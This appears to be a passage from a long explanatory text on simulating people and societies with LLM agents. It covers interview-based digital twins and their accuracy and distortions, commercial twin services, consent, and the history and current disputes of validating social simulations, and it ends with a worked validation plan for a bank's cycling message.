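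Agents acted out their descriptions in 366 of 400 trials. The researchers also checked whether personas drawn from real people's records were faithful to those records. Neither check shows that a real customer with the same characteristics would act as the agent did. In a trial of a meal-planning chatbot, none of 82 characteristics had a statistically reliable link with whether a GPT-5.5 agent said it would follow the plan. The researchers advise confirming important conclusions with real people.

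### Counting behaviours instead of personas

The number of personas says little about how many different ways of behaving a simulation contains.

| System | Personas or agents | Where the behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|
| New York model | 8.4 million | About 133 prompts in the 400-query test |
| OpenCity | 10,000 | Joint prompts, with separate memories |
| OASIS | Up to 1 million | A language model that reads each user's own profile and feed |
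| Billion-agent network | 1 billion | 10,000 profiles and a small imitation of a language model |
| S2-MAS | 500 million, of which 12 million ran | One small model trained on surveys |
| MatrAIx | 8.3 billion, with about 1,000 per model in most tasks | Three language models |

Extra agents reduce only the error that comes from chance. If one model and one prompt shift everybody's behaviour in the same direction, the typical error in a simulated share is

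√(shared error² + p · (1 − p) / N).

Suppose the shared error is ten percentage points, about as large as the effect of replacing "knows" with "learns" in Williams's town, and the probability p that an agent makes a given choice is 50%. The typical error is then 11.2 points with 100 agents and 10.0 points with either a million or a billion. Simulated survey answers also vary less than real ones, which adds to the problem because personas with different descriptions may make nearly the same choices.

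Full-sized populations are still useful where it matters who meets whom. An infection may die out in one neighbourhood and take off in another, and 300 agents cannot represent that. Simulating contacts takes much less computation than querying a language model, so it makes sense to simulate everyone's contacts but query the model about far fewer kinds of people. Instead of using 8.4 million queries to ask every simulated New Yorker one question, a researcher could run the 400 queries of Chopra and colleagues 21,000 times, with different wordings and models. The spread of the answers would show how much the forecast depends on the choice of model and wording, which adding personas cannot show.

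## Simulating particular people

A synthetic New Yorker shares an age and income with many real ones, and Isabella, who runs the café in Smallville, is fictional, so neither represents a particular real person. Rule-based modellers rarely tried to simulate named individuals. The 1966 simulation of the House of Representatives was an exception, but it predicted only votes on bills. To also predict one person's views on gun permits, banks and school prayer, a modeller would have had to write rules for that person on each subject.

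Given an interview with someone, a language model can try to answer almost any question in that person's place. Researchers call an LLM agent a digital twin if they build it from data about one real person to answer as that person would. They can then compare its answers with the person's own.

### Two hours with an interviewer

The best-known twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 1,052 American adults each spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project, a study of everyday life in the United States. The script began with the participant's life story, then covered family, work, health, politics, race, the police and money. A language model decided when to ask follow-up questions and asked an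 average of 82 per interview. Participants' answers averaged about 6,500 words.

The participants then took the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a 44-item personality test. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a participant, the program gives the LLM the transcript as a persona, along with up to four survey questions, and has it predict the person's answers. Unlike in Smallville, no formula selects which memories to include. The first version of the study used GPT-4o. A 2026 revision repeats the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, and the figures below come from that revision unless stated otherwise.

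### Matching people against themselves

The participants gave the same answer to only 79.5% of the GSS questions the second time. It would be unfair to expect an agent to match someone perfectly when that person does not, so Park and colleagues planned to report

normalised accuracy = the agent's match with the person / the person's match with themselves two weeks later.

Suppose Ana gives the same answer to 120 of 150 questions both times, and her agent matches 105 of her first answers. Its normalised accuracy is 105/120, or 87.5%.

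The table compares agents that had different information about the same people. The last column is the ratio of the average accuracies, which can differ slightly from the average of the individual ratios.

| Information about the person | Answers matched, out of 150 | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 91 | 60.4% | 76% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 90 | 59.7% | 75% |
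| Other survey answers | 104 | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 104 | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 109 | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 119 | 79.5% | 100% |

Agents given only the demographic facts (ideology, party, race, gender and age) reached a normalised accuracy of 76%, so the interview added 11 points. Survey answers helped just as much, although they had the advantage of coming from the same questionnaire as the questions the agents had to predict.

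A normalised accuracy of 100% would not make an agent a perfect copy. Suppose Ana answers yes to some questions 80% of the time, at random. If she answers them twice, her answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An agent that always says yes matches her 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 80/68, or 118%, even though it never says no and she sometimes does. The 2026 revision puts more weight on the plain accuracy and shows the retest figure beside it, which makes the results easier to interpret.

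### What the interview supplied

A long interview may contain the answers to a survey. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions because they nearly repeated interview questions. The interview agents' accuracy would have been 72.4% with those 27 included.

They also had an LLM read 200 transcripts for answers to the remaining questions. The transcript stated the answer 10.5% of the time and implied it another 31%. One participant, for example, had been on disability benefits for about 17 years, so they almost certainly had no supervisor at work. The interview agents were doing more than looking answers up, because they still beat the demographic agents by five points when the transcript neither stated nor implied the answer.

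The interviews did not help predict behaviour in the economic games. Agents with both the interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for agents with only demographic facts. The LLM that read the transcripts found grounds for inferring someone's move in only 5.5% of cases. This is a serious limitation for social simulation, where agents spend more time acting than giving opinions.

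In the psychology experiments, each participant saw one of two versions of a situation, such as a nursing-home employee switching patients' medicines either on purpose or by accident. Agents with both kinds of data got the direction of four of the five effects right. This is only weak evidence, because guessing at random would do at least that well 19% of the time, and in one experiment the participants themselves showed almost no effect.

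### Twins that answer new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins on a much wider range of questions. It used a public dataset in which Americans had answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given all of one person's answers as its persona. The researchers invited the real people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. They gave the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

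Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − average distance between the two answers / length of the scale.

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. A second measure was the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, calculated separately for each outcome.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
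|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of an LLM | 62.9% | 0.001 |

Compared with demographic facts, the richer personas raised the correlation by about a third but did not significantly change accuracy. A correlation of 0.2 is of limited practical use. If a company picked the half of its customers whose twins liked a product most, and the answers followed a bell curve, about 56% of those customers would like it more than the median customer does. The figure would be 55% if the company used demographic facts and 50% if it picked customers at random.

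Using other models and settings made little difference to the results. The researchers tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and the highest correlation they obtained with any set-up was 0.232. A summary of each person worked about as well as the full record, which was ten times as long.

### How a twin can match often and correlate weakly

Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, and 90 say yes and 10 say no. Their twins' answers split the same way, but only 2 of the 10 people who said no have twins that also said no.

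| | Twin says yes | Twin says no |
|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 82 | 8 |
| Person says no | 8 | 2 |

The twins' answers match those of their people 84% of the time, but the correlation is only 0.11. The match rate is high mostly because nearly everybody says yes. Shuffling the twins among the people at random would still give an average match rate of 82%. The correlation is low because the twins' answers barely help identify which people say no.

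A correlation can also mislead if it is calculated across questions instead of across people. Say Ana and Ben rate three things from 1 to 7. Both give holidays a 7 and traffic jams a 1, but Ana gives opera a 2 and Ben gives it a 6. Their twins both answer 7, 1 and 4. Each twin's answers have a correlation of 0.93 with those of the person it simulates, but because the twins' answers are identical, an opera house could not use them to decide whether to invite Ana or Ben. Peng and colleagues point out that the much higher correlation in the interview study was calculated this way, across questions for each participant.

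Giving agents more information about people can help rank those people correctly without making any individual answer more accurate. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Agents given only demographics answer 3 for both, while digital twins given more information about each person answer 3 and 5. Every answer is still one point off, but the twins' answers correctly show which person feels less in control.

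Some of the weakness lies in the data and not in the language model. Peng and colleagues gave the same personal records to a conventional prediction program and trained it on other people's answers to each new question. Even when it was trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so 500 answers about a person apparently do not determine what that person will say next. The program needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. Twins do save some work, because they need no answers to the new question.

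This may also explain why extra information raised accuracy by 12 points in the interview study and by almost nothing here. GSS questions cover politics, religion and work, which the interview discussed at length. A personality test is less relevant to how someone will rate the creativity of an idea. Park and colleagues advise against interviewing people about fashion to predict their answers about exercise.

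### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins differed systematically from their people.

| Distortion | Example |
|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes |
| Stereotyping | Twins' answers were on average 13% of the scale away from those of agents with demographic facts only, but 25% away from their own people's |
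| Uneven representation | Twins were more accurate for educated, well-off and politically moderate people |
| Ideological bias | Twins were more willing than their people to accept algorithms in hiring |
| Hyper-rationality | Twins tended to know all the answers to factual questions that people often got wrong |

The first of these is the variance compression already seen in silicon samples, which 500 answers per person did not remove. It comes partly from guessing well. If the available information correlates only 0.2 with people's answers, the guesses with the smallest squared error vary just a fifth as much as the answers do. Best guesses for a group will always look too uniform, so a researcher has to decide whether a twin should give its best guess or a realistic answer.

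The evidence for stereotyping is less clear than the comparison suggests. Both sets of agents ran on the same language model, which makes them alike for reasons unrelated to demographics. People are also inconsistent, which adds to the distance between them and their twins.

The most worrying example concerns people's tendency to stick with defaults, the options they get if they do nothing. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, most likely because the classic experiment was in the training data.

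Park and colleagues measured a similar list of eight distortions in their own agents. Adding the interview and survey answers closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic agents and people. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 1 and the demographic agents' answers had one of 0.5, closing that much of the gap would raise the agents' standard deviation to about 0.77. Accuracy still differed between political groups, and the agents remained too rational in the economic games. The two studies reached different conclusions about how much personal data helps, but both found the same kinds of error in agents that had been given it.

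### Models trained on people's choices

Park and colleagues also tried changing the language model itself. They trained an open model on other participants' self-reports and answers to the GSS questions, which raised accuracy to 75.2%, the best result in their study. However, someone has to ask many people a question before a model can learn from the answers. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, expects language models to be better at filling in missing survey answers than at predicting responses to new situations. A model trained this way is well suited to filling in missing answers.

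Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues applied such training to psychology experiments to create Centaur, a model they presented in Nature in 2025. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and trained a version of Meta's Llama model to predict each choice from the text before it. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. It could also predict choices in some tasks with a new story or structure.

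Psychologists disagree about what this accuracy shows. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and other critics argue that a program can predict choices without making them as people do. They found that Centaur could recall 256 digits, whereas most people can recall about seven. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues accept that Centaur predicts well but found that its behaviour differed from people's when it produced a series of choices itself.

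A program can predict a person's choices well and still simulate that person badly. Suppose a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and stays with the same one nine times out of ten. A program that copies the participant's last choice will be right 90% of the time. But if it plays alone, copying its own last choice, it will never switch machines. The next choice is easier to predict when the program sees the person's real previous choices, which an agent in a simulated society does not have.

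Centaur is also a model of participants in general and learns about an individual only from that person's choices in the prompt. Peng and colleagues' twins did worse when built on Centaur than when built on GPT. The researchers suggest that the older Llama model or the unfamiliar question format may explain the difference, so this is not a decisive test of the training method.

### Twins for sale

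Companies are already paying for simulated customers. Simile, a start-up that Park and two of his co-authors helped to found, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). Less than six months earlier, it had raised $100 million. Its clients include Deloitte, the finance app Wealthfront and CVS Health, an American pharmacy and insurance company. In autumn 2025, CVS used 400,000 of Simile's AI twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile says it eventually wants to model everyone on earth.

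The company claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%, which is hard to interpret without the measure and a baseline. On the scale that Peng and colleagues used, random answers score 63%, and in the yes-or-no example above, twins that could barely tell people apart matched their answers 84% of the time. The academic study is better evidence that interviews improve predictions of survey answers, but it found no such improvement in games with real money. Taking medicine is also a behavior, and what people say about it may not reliably predict what they do.

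CVS could test the twins directly by sending one group of patients the reminder the twins preferred and another group its usual reminder, then comparing how many in each group refilled their prescriptions. A clear difference would be better evidence than a list of clients, who may have bought the service because it is quick and cheap.

Park and colleagues designed their study and collected the data before Simile existed, but they revised the paper afterwards. Stanford University holds the interviews, and the participants' consent allows only academic use, so Simile cannot sell digital twins of those 1,052 people.

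### Consent to being simulated

The researchers spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with the university's ethics board. Participants learned that the researchers would build models to simulate how participants might behave, and that other academics might use these models. The researchers replaced names with pseudonyms but warned that a life story is hard to make anonymous and that later models might infer more from it. Participants can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years the researchers will try to honour requests to remove data.

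A person can easily withdraw when their transcript is used only in a prompt, because deleting the transcript also removes their twin. A model trained on many people's answers has no separate part for each person, so removing one person's influence generally means retraining it. Consent forms should distinguish between these uses.

The interviews also contain information about people who never agreed to take part. The script includes questions about the health of loved ones and arrests of relatives and friends. A digital twin of Ana could therefore reveal something about her brother, and he could not withdraw that information.

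Other researchers use public material. *InterviewSim* (2026) builds simulations of real people from archived interviews, so it can cover many more people. But people who spoke to a journalist agreed to have their answers read, and probably never considered that a program might use them to generate new ones. In my view, the public availability of an interview justifies studying what the person said, but not publishing new opinions in their name.

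### Answering in someone's place

In Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals personalities with impressive accuracy*, Park compares the agents to a good friend or therapist who can predict how a person would answer. The comparison also suggests a limit, since nobody would let a friend vote on a person's behalf, even if the friend could guess that person's choice.

How closely a twin should resemble a person depends on who is using it and why. Jessica points out that people would want an agent that negotiates for them to be more rational than they are, whereas a company studying its customers needs twins that share their biases. A twin that knows more than Ana might therefore advise her well but misrepresent her in a survey. Peng and colleagues likewise think twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies.

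The harm from a wrong answer also depends on the use. If a researcher tries out a questionnaire on twins and then gives it to real people, the people's answers will correct many of the mistakes. If an employer asks its workers' twins about a new shift pattern instead of the workers, nobody corrects the mistakes. If the twins were as accurate as the best agents without special training, about 27 of every 100 answers would differ from the workers' own, and most of the errors might be about the groups that twins represent worst.

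A twin also goes out of date. Park's interviews took place in the summer of 2024, and since then participants may have changed jobs, had children or changed their minds about politics. An employer who consulted a twin from that summer would get answers based on the worker's views in 2024, but could ask the worker directly for current ones.

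## How simulations are checked, and why the standards are disputed

Researchers can compare a digital twin with the person it copies, but they seldom have such an exact comparison for a simulated society, which may represent something that never happened, such as Britain going through 2020 without a lockdown. Modellers have therefore long disagreed about validation, the testing of whether a model represents its subject well enough for its intended purpose, and language models have reopened the dispute.

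### A field with its own journal and software

In 1967 Naylor and Finger called simulation models without proper validation "void of meaning", according to Larooij and Törnberg's *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025). Naylor and Finger wanted modellers to state their assumptions, test as many as possible against evidence, and then compare the model's results with the real system's. In 1974 the political scientist Hayward Alker published an article called *Computer Simulations: Inelegant Mathematics and Worse Social Science*. Modellers still hear both complaints, that a run of a program proves less than a theorem and that its rules may rest on little more than the modeller's intuition.

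Shared software made simulation easier in the 1990s. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute developed Swarm, which supplied parts that every ABM needs, such as a clock and a schedule for the agents. NetLogo, which Uri Wilensky released in 1999, added a simple programming language and a library of ready-made models, so a beginner could run Schelling's model within minutes. The Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation (JASSS), free to read online since 1998, published replications and criticism as well as new models.

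From about 2010 the field lost influence. Websites and phones recorded what millions of people did, and computational social scientists could study those records directly. Journals increasingly expected modellers to fit and test their models against such data, which many modellers could not do. Larooij and Törnberg add that many social scientists distrusted explanations in which social order emerges from individuals, because such explanations left out institutions.

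### One pattern, several mechanisms

Reproducing a pattern is weak evidence for a model, as Epstein accepted, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. In the six-person cycling model without the extra friendship, the number of cyclists rises from 1 to 3, then 5, then 6 as the habit passes between neighbours. The numbers would be the same if colleagues had no influence on each other and their employer got them cycling by giving free bicycles to two people, then two more, then one.

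Adjustable settings make a good fit even easier to achieve. Larooij and Törnberg quote the mathematician John von Neumann's joke that with four parameters he could fit an elephant. Suppose a town counts 10, 20 and 26 cyclists in three successive years. A quadratic curve has three adjustable coefficients, so it can pass through all three points. But the same curve forecasts 28, 26, 20 and 10 cyclists for the next four years, and an impossible minus 4 for the eighth year.

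The remedy for free settings is to vary them and see what changes, but the number of runs grows quickly. A model with five settings, each with ten possible values, has 100,000 combinations, and most models need several runs of each.

### A result that depended on one symbol

Published models also often resisted reproduction, and some findings turned out to be the product of software errors. One well-documented case began in 2001, when Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod reported in Nature that agents could cooperate without meeting repeatedly or knowing each other's reputations. Each agent had a tag, which was a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. It helped another agent, at a small cost to itself, if

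|own tag − other's tag| ≤ own tolerance.

Agents with higher scores left more offspring, and helping became common.

For *Replication, Replication and Replication* (2003), Bruce Edmonds and David Hales rebuilt a published model in two independent versions. Their versions agreed with each other but not with the published results. The original article had not specified which of two agents reproduces when their scores are equal, and this detail affected how much the agents helped each other.

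After matching the original, Edmonds and Hales found a bigger problem. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so two agents with identical tags always met the condition, since 0 ≤ 0. Agents therefore could not refuse to help their own copies. When Edmonds and Hales changed ≤ to <, which made refusal possible, cooperation collapsed. The original program ran correctly, but because a rule compelled the cooperation, the results supported a much less interesting conclusion than the article drew.

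### Rebuilding, describing and testing against several patterns

Independent rebuilding exposed that flaw, but researchers have to decide what counts as a match. *Aligning Simulation Models*, which compared Sugarscape with Axelrod's culture model, distinguishes three standards. Two programs may produce identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable distributions of results, or only the same relationships, such as more traits leading to more cultural regions. Programs that draw their own random numbers can rarely meet the first standard. The third is easy to meet, and two models can meet it even if the size of an effect differs between them.

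Rebuilding a model also requires a complete description of it. In 2006 Volker Grimm and colleagues proposed a standard format called ODD, for Overview, Design concepts and Details. The overview covers the model's purpose, its agents and their states, and the order of events. The design concepts include how agents sense, learn and interact, and where the model uses randomness. The details cover the starting conditions, any outside data and every rule in full. A tie-breaking rule belongs in the details, so a reader would notice if it were missing.

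For an LLM agent, a full description must also include the exact model, the prompts, the temperature and the method for turning replies into actions. *ODD+LLM* (2026) adapts the format to such agents. Even with a full description, researchers cannot repeat a run once the supplier has withdrawn the model.

Grimm and colleagues also promoted testing a model against several patterns at once, an approach called pattern-oriented modelling. In the cycling example, neighbourly influence and free bicycles both give the series 1, 3, 5, 6. But under influence, Ben and Farid always start first, then Chloe and Eva, then Dan. If the employer instead picks people at random, the chance of that order is 1/10 for the first pair and 1/3 for the second, or 1 in 30 overall. A second pattern that the modeller did not use to fit the model can therefore help distinguish between explanations that both match the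 first.

### Thirty-five simulations with language models

Larooij and Törnberg asked whether researchers who use LLM agents had adopted such checks. For the version of their review published in Artificial Intelligence Review, they searched the Scopus database on 27 March 2025 and found 209 papers. They added others from reference lists, then kept only original studies that aimed to simulate human social behaviour with several interacting LLM agents. This excluded silicon samples and the interview-based twins, whose agents do not interact. Thirty-five papers remained, and a single person classified them.

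| How researchers validated the simulation | Main method in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known social patterns | 14 papers | Echo chambers form, as they are said to online |
| Judgement by people or LLMs | 12 | Crowdworkers rate whether a conversation seems human |
| Data produced by people | 12 | Simulated posts spread as far as real ones |
| Other models | 2 | The results resemble an earlier simulation's |
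| Internal consistency | 1 | The results survive a change of settings |

The counts add up to more than 35 because some papers had more than one main method. Fifteen papers relied entirely on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as their primary method. Some researchers had an LLM judge whether LLM agents were realistic, which is circular. Comparing results with well-known patterns can also mislead, because those patterns may already be in the LLM's training data.

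About half the papers included an objective comparison with something outside the model. Larooij and Törnberg found that even these comparisons often didn't test the behavior that mattered for the simulation's purpose. For instance, researchers who want to know how a ranking algorithm affects a social network may test whether the simulated posts read like real ones. Unless the algorithm responds to writing style, they would learn more by testing when simulated users share a post and how those users react to what they see.

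In their April 2025 preprint, Larooij and Törnberg wrote that the studies showed "limited awareness of historical debates". In the abstract of the published version, they left out this criticism and conceded that researchers increasingly acknowledge the need for validation. The milder wording seems fairer, although researchers who know that validation matters may still not know what earlier modellers learned about it.

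They also found that most of the studies relied on a single run. Cost is one reason. A simulation with 100 agents, ten interactions per agent per step and 100 steps needs 100,000 calls to the LLM. They estimate that, with short prompts, these calls would cost $5 with the cheapest OpenAI model of June 2025 and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs, or $5,000 with the cheap model. They put the total for GPT-4.1 at half a million dollars, but 1,000 runs at $100 each would cost $100,000.

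A second review found more testing for robustness. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 21 papers that came from leading AI conferences or had many citations. They judged that 20 had tested whether their results held up when prompts, models or settings changed, though nine of those had done so only partly. Several papers appear in both reviews, so the reviewers must have differed in what they accepted as a test.

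### Whether the obstacles can be overcome

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language models make the old problems worse. They warn of unreadable rules, stereotypes, and erratic behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Earlier modellers could defend a model as simple enough to understand or as closely fitted to evidence, but LLM simulations are usually neither.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues are more hopeful. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), they describe five obstacles and consider all of them tractable.

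| Obstacle | What goes wrong | A proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Simulated people are too alike | Put interviews or other rich personal data in the prompt |
| Bias | The model is wrong about particular groups | Convey background indirectly, for example through names and places |
| Sycophancy | Answers are too agreeable | Have the model predict as an expert, not play the person |
| Alienness | Right answers come from processes unlike people's | Check fine details as well as averages |
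| Generalisation | Accuracy fails in new situations | Keep testing in unfamiliar settings as models improve |

One game they discuss shows the first obstacle. Two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, and a player who names exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra points. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17. The language models tested almost always chose 19 or 20.

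They point out that training models to avoid stereotypes can make simulations less accurate. A model asked to simulate chief executives might make half of them women, although about 90% of the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies were men in 2024.

As evidence of promise, Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Luke Hewitt and others had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Anthis and colleagues report that it predicted 91% of the variation in average effects after correction for measurement error, but Hewitt's figure was a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to about 83%. That is still impressive, and the predictions were also accurate for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in the training data.

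But the people in those experiments answered alone. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed only simulations in which agents interact, so the two papers draw on largely separate evidence, and accurate predictions of individual answers do not guarantee accurate predictions of interaction. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how interaction changes the effect of a small difference in the way a persona is written. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same strategic persona, written in either a plain or a more descriptive format. They cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one, a gap of 75 percentage points. When the agents played against four fixed strategies instead, the same change of format moved cooperation by an average of 27 points. Interaction also enlarged the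 effect with a Claude and a Gemini model, but reduced it with a DeepSeek model. Researchers therefore can't work out the error in a simulated society from the error in a single agent.

The two sides disagree less about current uses than their papers' titles suggest. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where finding an interesting possibility matters more than avoiding false alarms. Larooij and Törnberg suggest a similar use in the early stages of theorising. Taillandier and colleagues would also use LLM agents in training games and interactive simulations, but have doubts about using them to explain or predict. The two sides disagree mainly about whether better models and prompts will allow wider uses. Progress on individual answers supports Anthis and colleagues, but only tests on interacting groups can settle the question.

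### Limits on what researchers may claim

Wu and colleagues propose that researchers base each claim on what they have checked. If the agents' average behaviour matches people's but varies too little, researchers may report qualitative patterns in the group, such as opinions forming clusters. They should be cautious about exact shares and should not interpret any single agent's path. If the average is wrong as well, the simulation may not apply to people at all.

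Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 papers, 14 of which compared the agents with some evidence about people. All 14 checked the average, and nine checked the variation, which was usually lower among the agents than among people. Wu and colleagues also ask what a simulation adds if its agents are almost identical, since a formula can often predict what identical agents will do.

I think their boundary is sensible but too generous in one respect, because too little variation can reverse a qualitative pattern. Suppose each of 100 people has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts, then the person with threshold 1, and so on until everyone has acted. Now suppose an LLM produces thresholds spread evenly from 40 to 59 instead. The average is still 49.5, but nobody acts, because everyone needs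 at least 40 others to go first.

Wu and colleagues partly allow for this by classing tipping points among the questions that require realistic variation. Nine of the 21 papers addressed such questions, and only four of the nine checked both the average and the variation.

They also recommend that researchers look for studies that contradict their own. For example, Fontana and colleagues found that some models readily forgave defection, whereas Elif Akata and others found models that never cooperated again after one defection. A researcher who cited only one of these studies could present a feature of a particular model and prompt as a general finding about LLM agents.

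### What surrounds the agents

More varied agents would not satisfy Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*. They first object to treating agents as stand-ins for people just because the agents play their roles convincingly. An agent can talk like a voter and still decide in a way no voter does. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) borrow the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers correctly but not in the way most people do. Zhao and colleagues want modellers who offer an explanation to state which parts of the program correspond to which parts of the real process, and what evidence supports the match.

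Li and Tao's second objection is that much of social life depends on things other than conversation, such as prices, laws and what a website shows. Simulations often leave these vague or bury them in the prompt. Even the order in which agents act can decide the result. In Arthur's bar problem, if people arrive one at a time and can see how many are inside, the first 59 go in and the rest go home, so nobody has to predict how many others will come.

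Describing a new subsidy in every agent's prompt also builds in a hidden assumption that the whole population has heard of it. If only 30% of people ever heard of the subsidy, and 40% of those people applied, the simulation would forecast that 40% of the population applies, when the true figure would be 12%.

Li and Tao therefore want researchers to specify separately what each agent can see, when it may act, and how its actions change the world. Researchers could then vary one of these at a time and check whether the result moves in a sensible direction. Li and Tao also want researchers to report results with their full uncertainty instead of presenting a few chosen transcripts.

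Li and Tao answer two likely objections. The first, which they attribute to Anthis and colleagues, is that sufficiently humanlike agents would produce a realistic society by themselves. Li and Tao respond that realistic agents in an unrealistic environment will behave unrealistically as a group. The bar example supports this, since the same people produce different crowds under different arrangements.

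The second reply is that writing out the environment brings back the rigid rules that language models were supposed to replace. Li and Tao concede the tension but point out that leaving a rule unwritten only moves the assumption into the prompt or the program's default settings, where readers are less likely to find it. This seems right to me, although each part their scheme separates is one more thing to measure, and for many societies nobody has the data.

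### Societies that interpret themselves

In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) raise a more basic objection to simulating society with simple rules. They distinguish two meanings of complexity. A flock of birds is complex because many simple parts interact, while a society is also complex because its members interpret it. Nations, races and markets exist only because people believe in them, and people can read what social scientists write about them and change their behaviour in response. If a study reported that a neighbourhood tips at a certain share of white residents, estate agents could use the figure to start a panic.

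Schelling's model starts with two groups and their preferences. Törnberg and Uitermark argue that a serious study of segregation would have to explain how people came to see themselves as two groups.

Some researchers think LLM agents could help because they can argue about a norm or redefine it. The same researchers warn of training-data contamination, and of training texts in which some groups and languages appear far more than others. Agents that can talk also don't, by themselves, represent institutions or inherited inequality.

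Defenders of simple models can partly answer this with Arthur's bar problem, in which a forecast that everyone shares proves wrong because everyone acts on it. The example shows that written rules can represent one kind of feedback between knowledge and behaviour, but they can't represent people deciding to treat the bar as a protest meeting unless the modeller anticipated that.

Other replies come from the same debate among sociologists, which *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?* (2026) introduces. Pardo-Guerra, in *Machine Demons*, argues that enthusiasts for machine learning confuse Laplace's idea that complete data would allow exact prediction with Auguste Comte's "social physics", which looked for regularities. On this reading, researchers may still find patterns in a society they cannot predict exactly. *Is Language Social Action?* argues that sociology itself has paid too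 little attention to language to judge what talking agents contribute.

Self-interpretation limits how long a validation result lasts, but I don't think it makes validation pointless. A simulation that passed a test last year may fail once people have learned about the finding, so researchers should repeat the test. They should also measure a simulation's realism in the setting they fitted it for. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) reached this conclusion in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, after trying to imitate social media users in English and German.

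### A validation plan for one simulation

Suppose a bank has 120 branches with about 50 employees each and wants more employees to cycle to work. It is considering a weekly message that tells them how many colleagues at their branch cycle. In a simulation with LLM agents, the message raises the share of cyclists by 8 percentage points after 12 weeks in the 60 branches where cycling is common. In the 60 where it is rare, the message lowers the share by 4 points because it reveals how unusual cycling is. All the figures are invented. The claim to test is that the message works through social influence.

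1. **Describe the model.** The researchers write it up in the ODD format, with the exact LLMs, prompts and settings. They also record who reads the message each week, using the bank's figures on how many staff open such emails instead of assuming that everyone does.

2. **Compare individual choices.** Before the trial, they ask several hundred employees whether they would cycle next week if 2, 10 or 25 of their 50 colleagues did, and put the same questions to the agents. They compare the spread of the answers as well as the averages. Since people may not do what they say, they also compare the agents with past records from the bicycle sheds.

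3. **Change what should not matter.** They try ten wordings of the prompt and three LLMs, with 20 runs for each combination of message and type of branch. One branch needs 50 · 12 = 600 decisions per run, so the 2,400 runs need 1.44 million. At the prices Larooij and Törnberg used, this would cost between $72 and $1,440 with short prompts. Suppose the forecast gap between the two types of branch, 12 points in the main version, ranges from 7 to 16.

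4. **Add simpler rivals.** One rival is a written threshold rule fitted to the employees' answers. The other treats the message as a mere reminder that has the same effect everywhere, so it forecasts a gap of zero.

5. **Run the trial.** The researchers publish all the forecasts first. They then choose half of the branches of each type at random to receive the message with the number, while the others receive the same message without it.

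The last step is the one that could refute the simulation. *SocioVerse2* (2026) makes the general point that comparing two simulated futures shows only what follows from the model's assumptions, and that claims about real effects need outside evidence. If changes in cycling have a standard deviation of 8 points between branches, the standard error of the measured gap is

8 · √(4/30) = 2.9 points,

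because there are four groups of 30 branches. A measured gap of zero would have a 95% interval from about −6 to 6, which excludes even the lowest forecast of 7. The researchers would then have to give up the claim that the message works in the way the simulation described.

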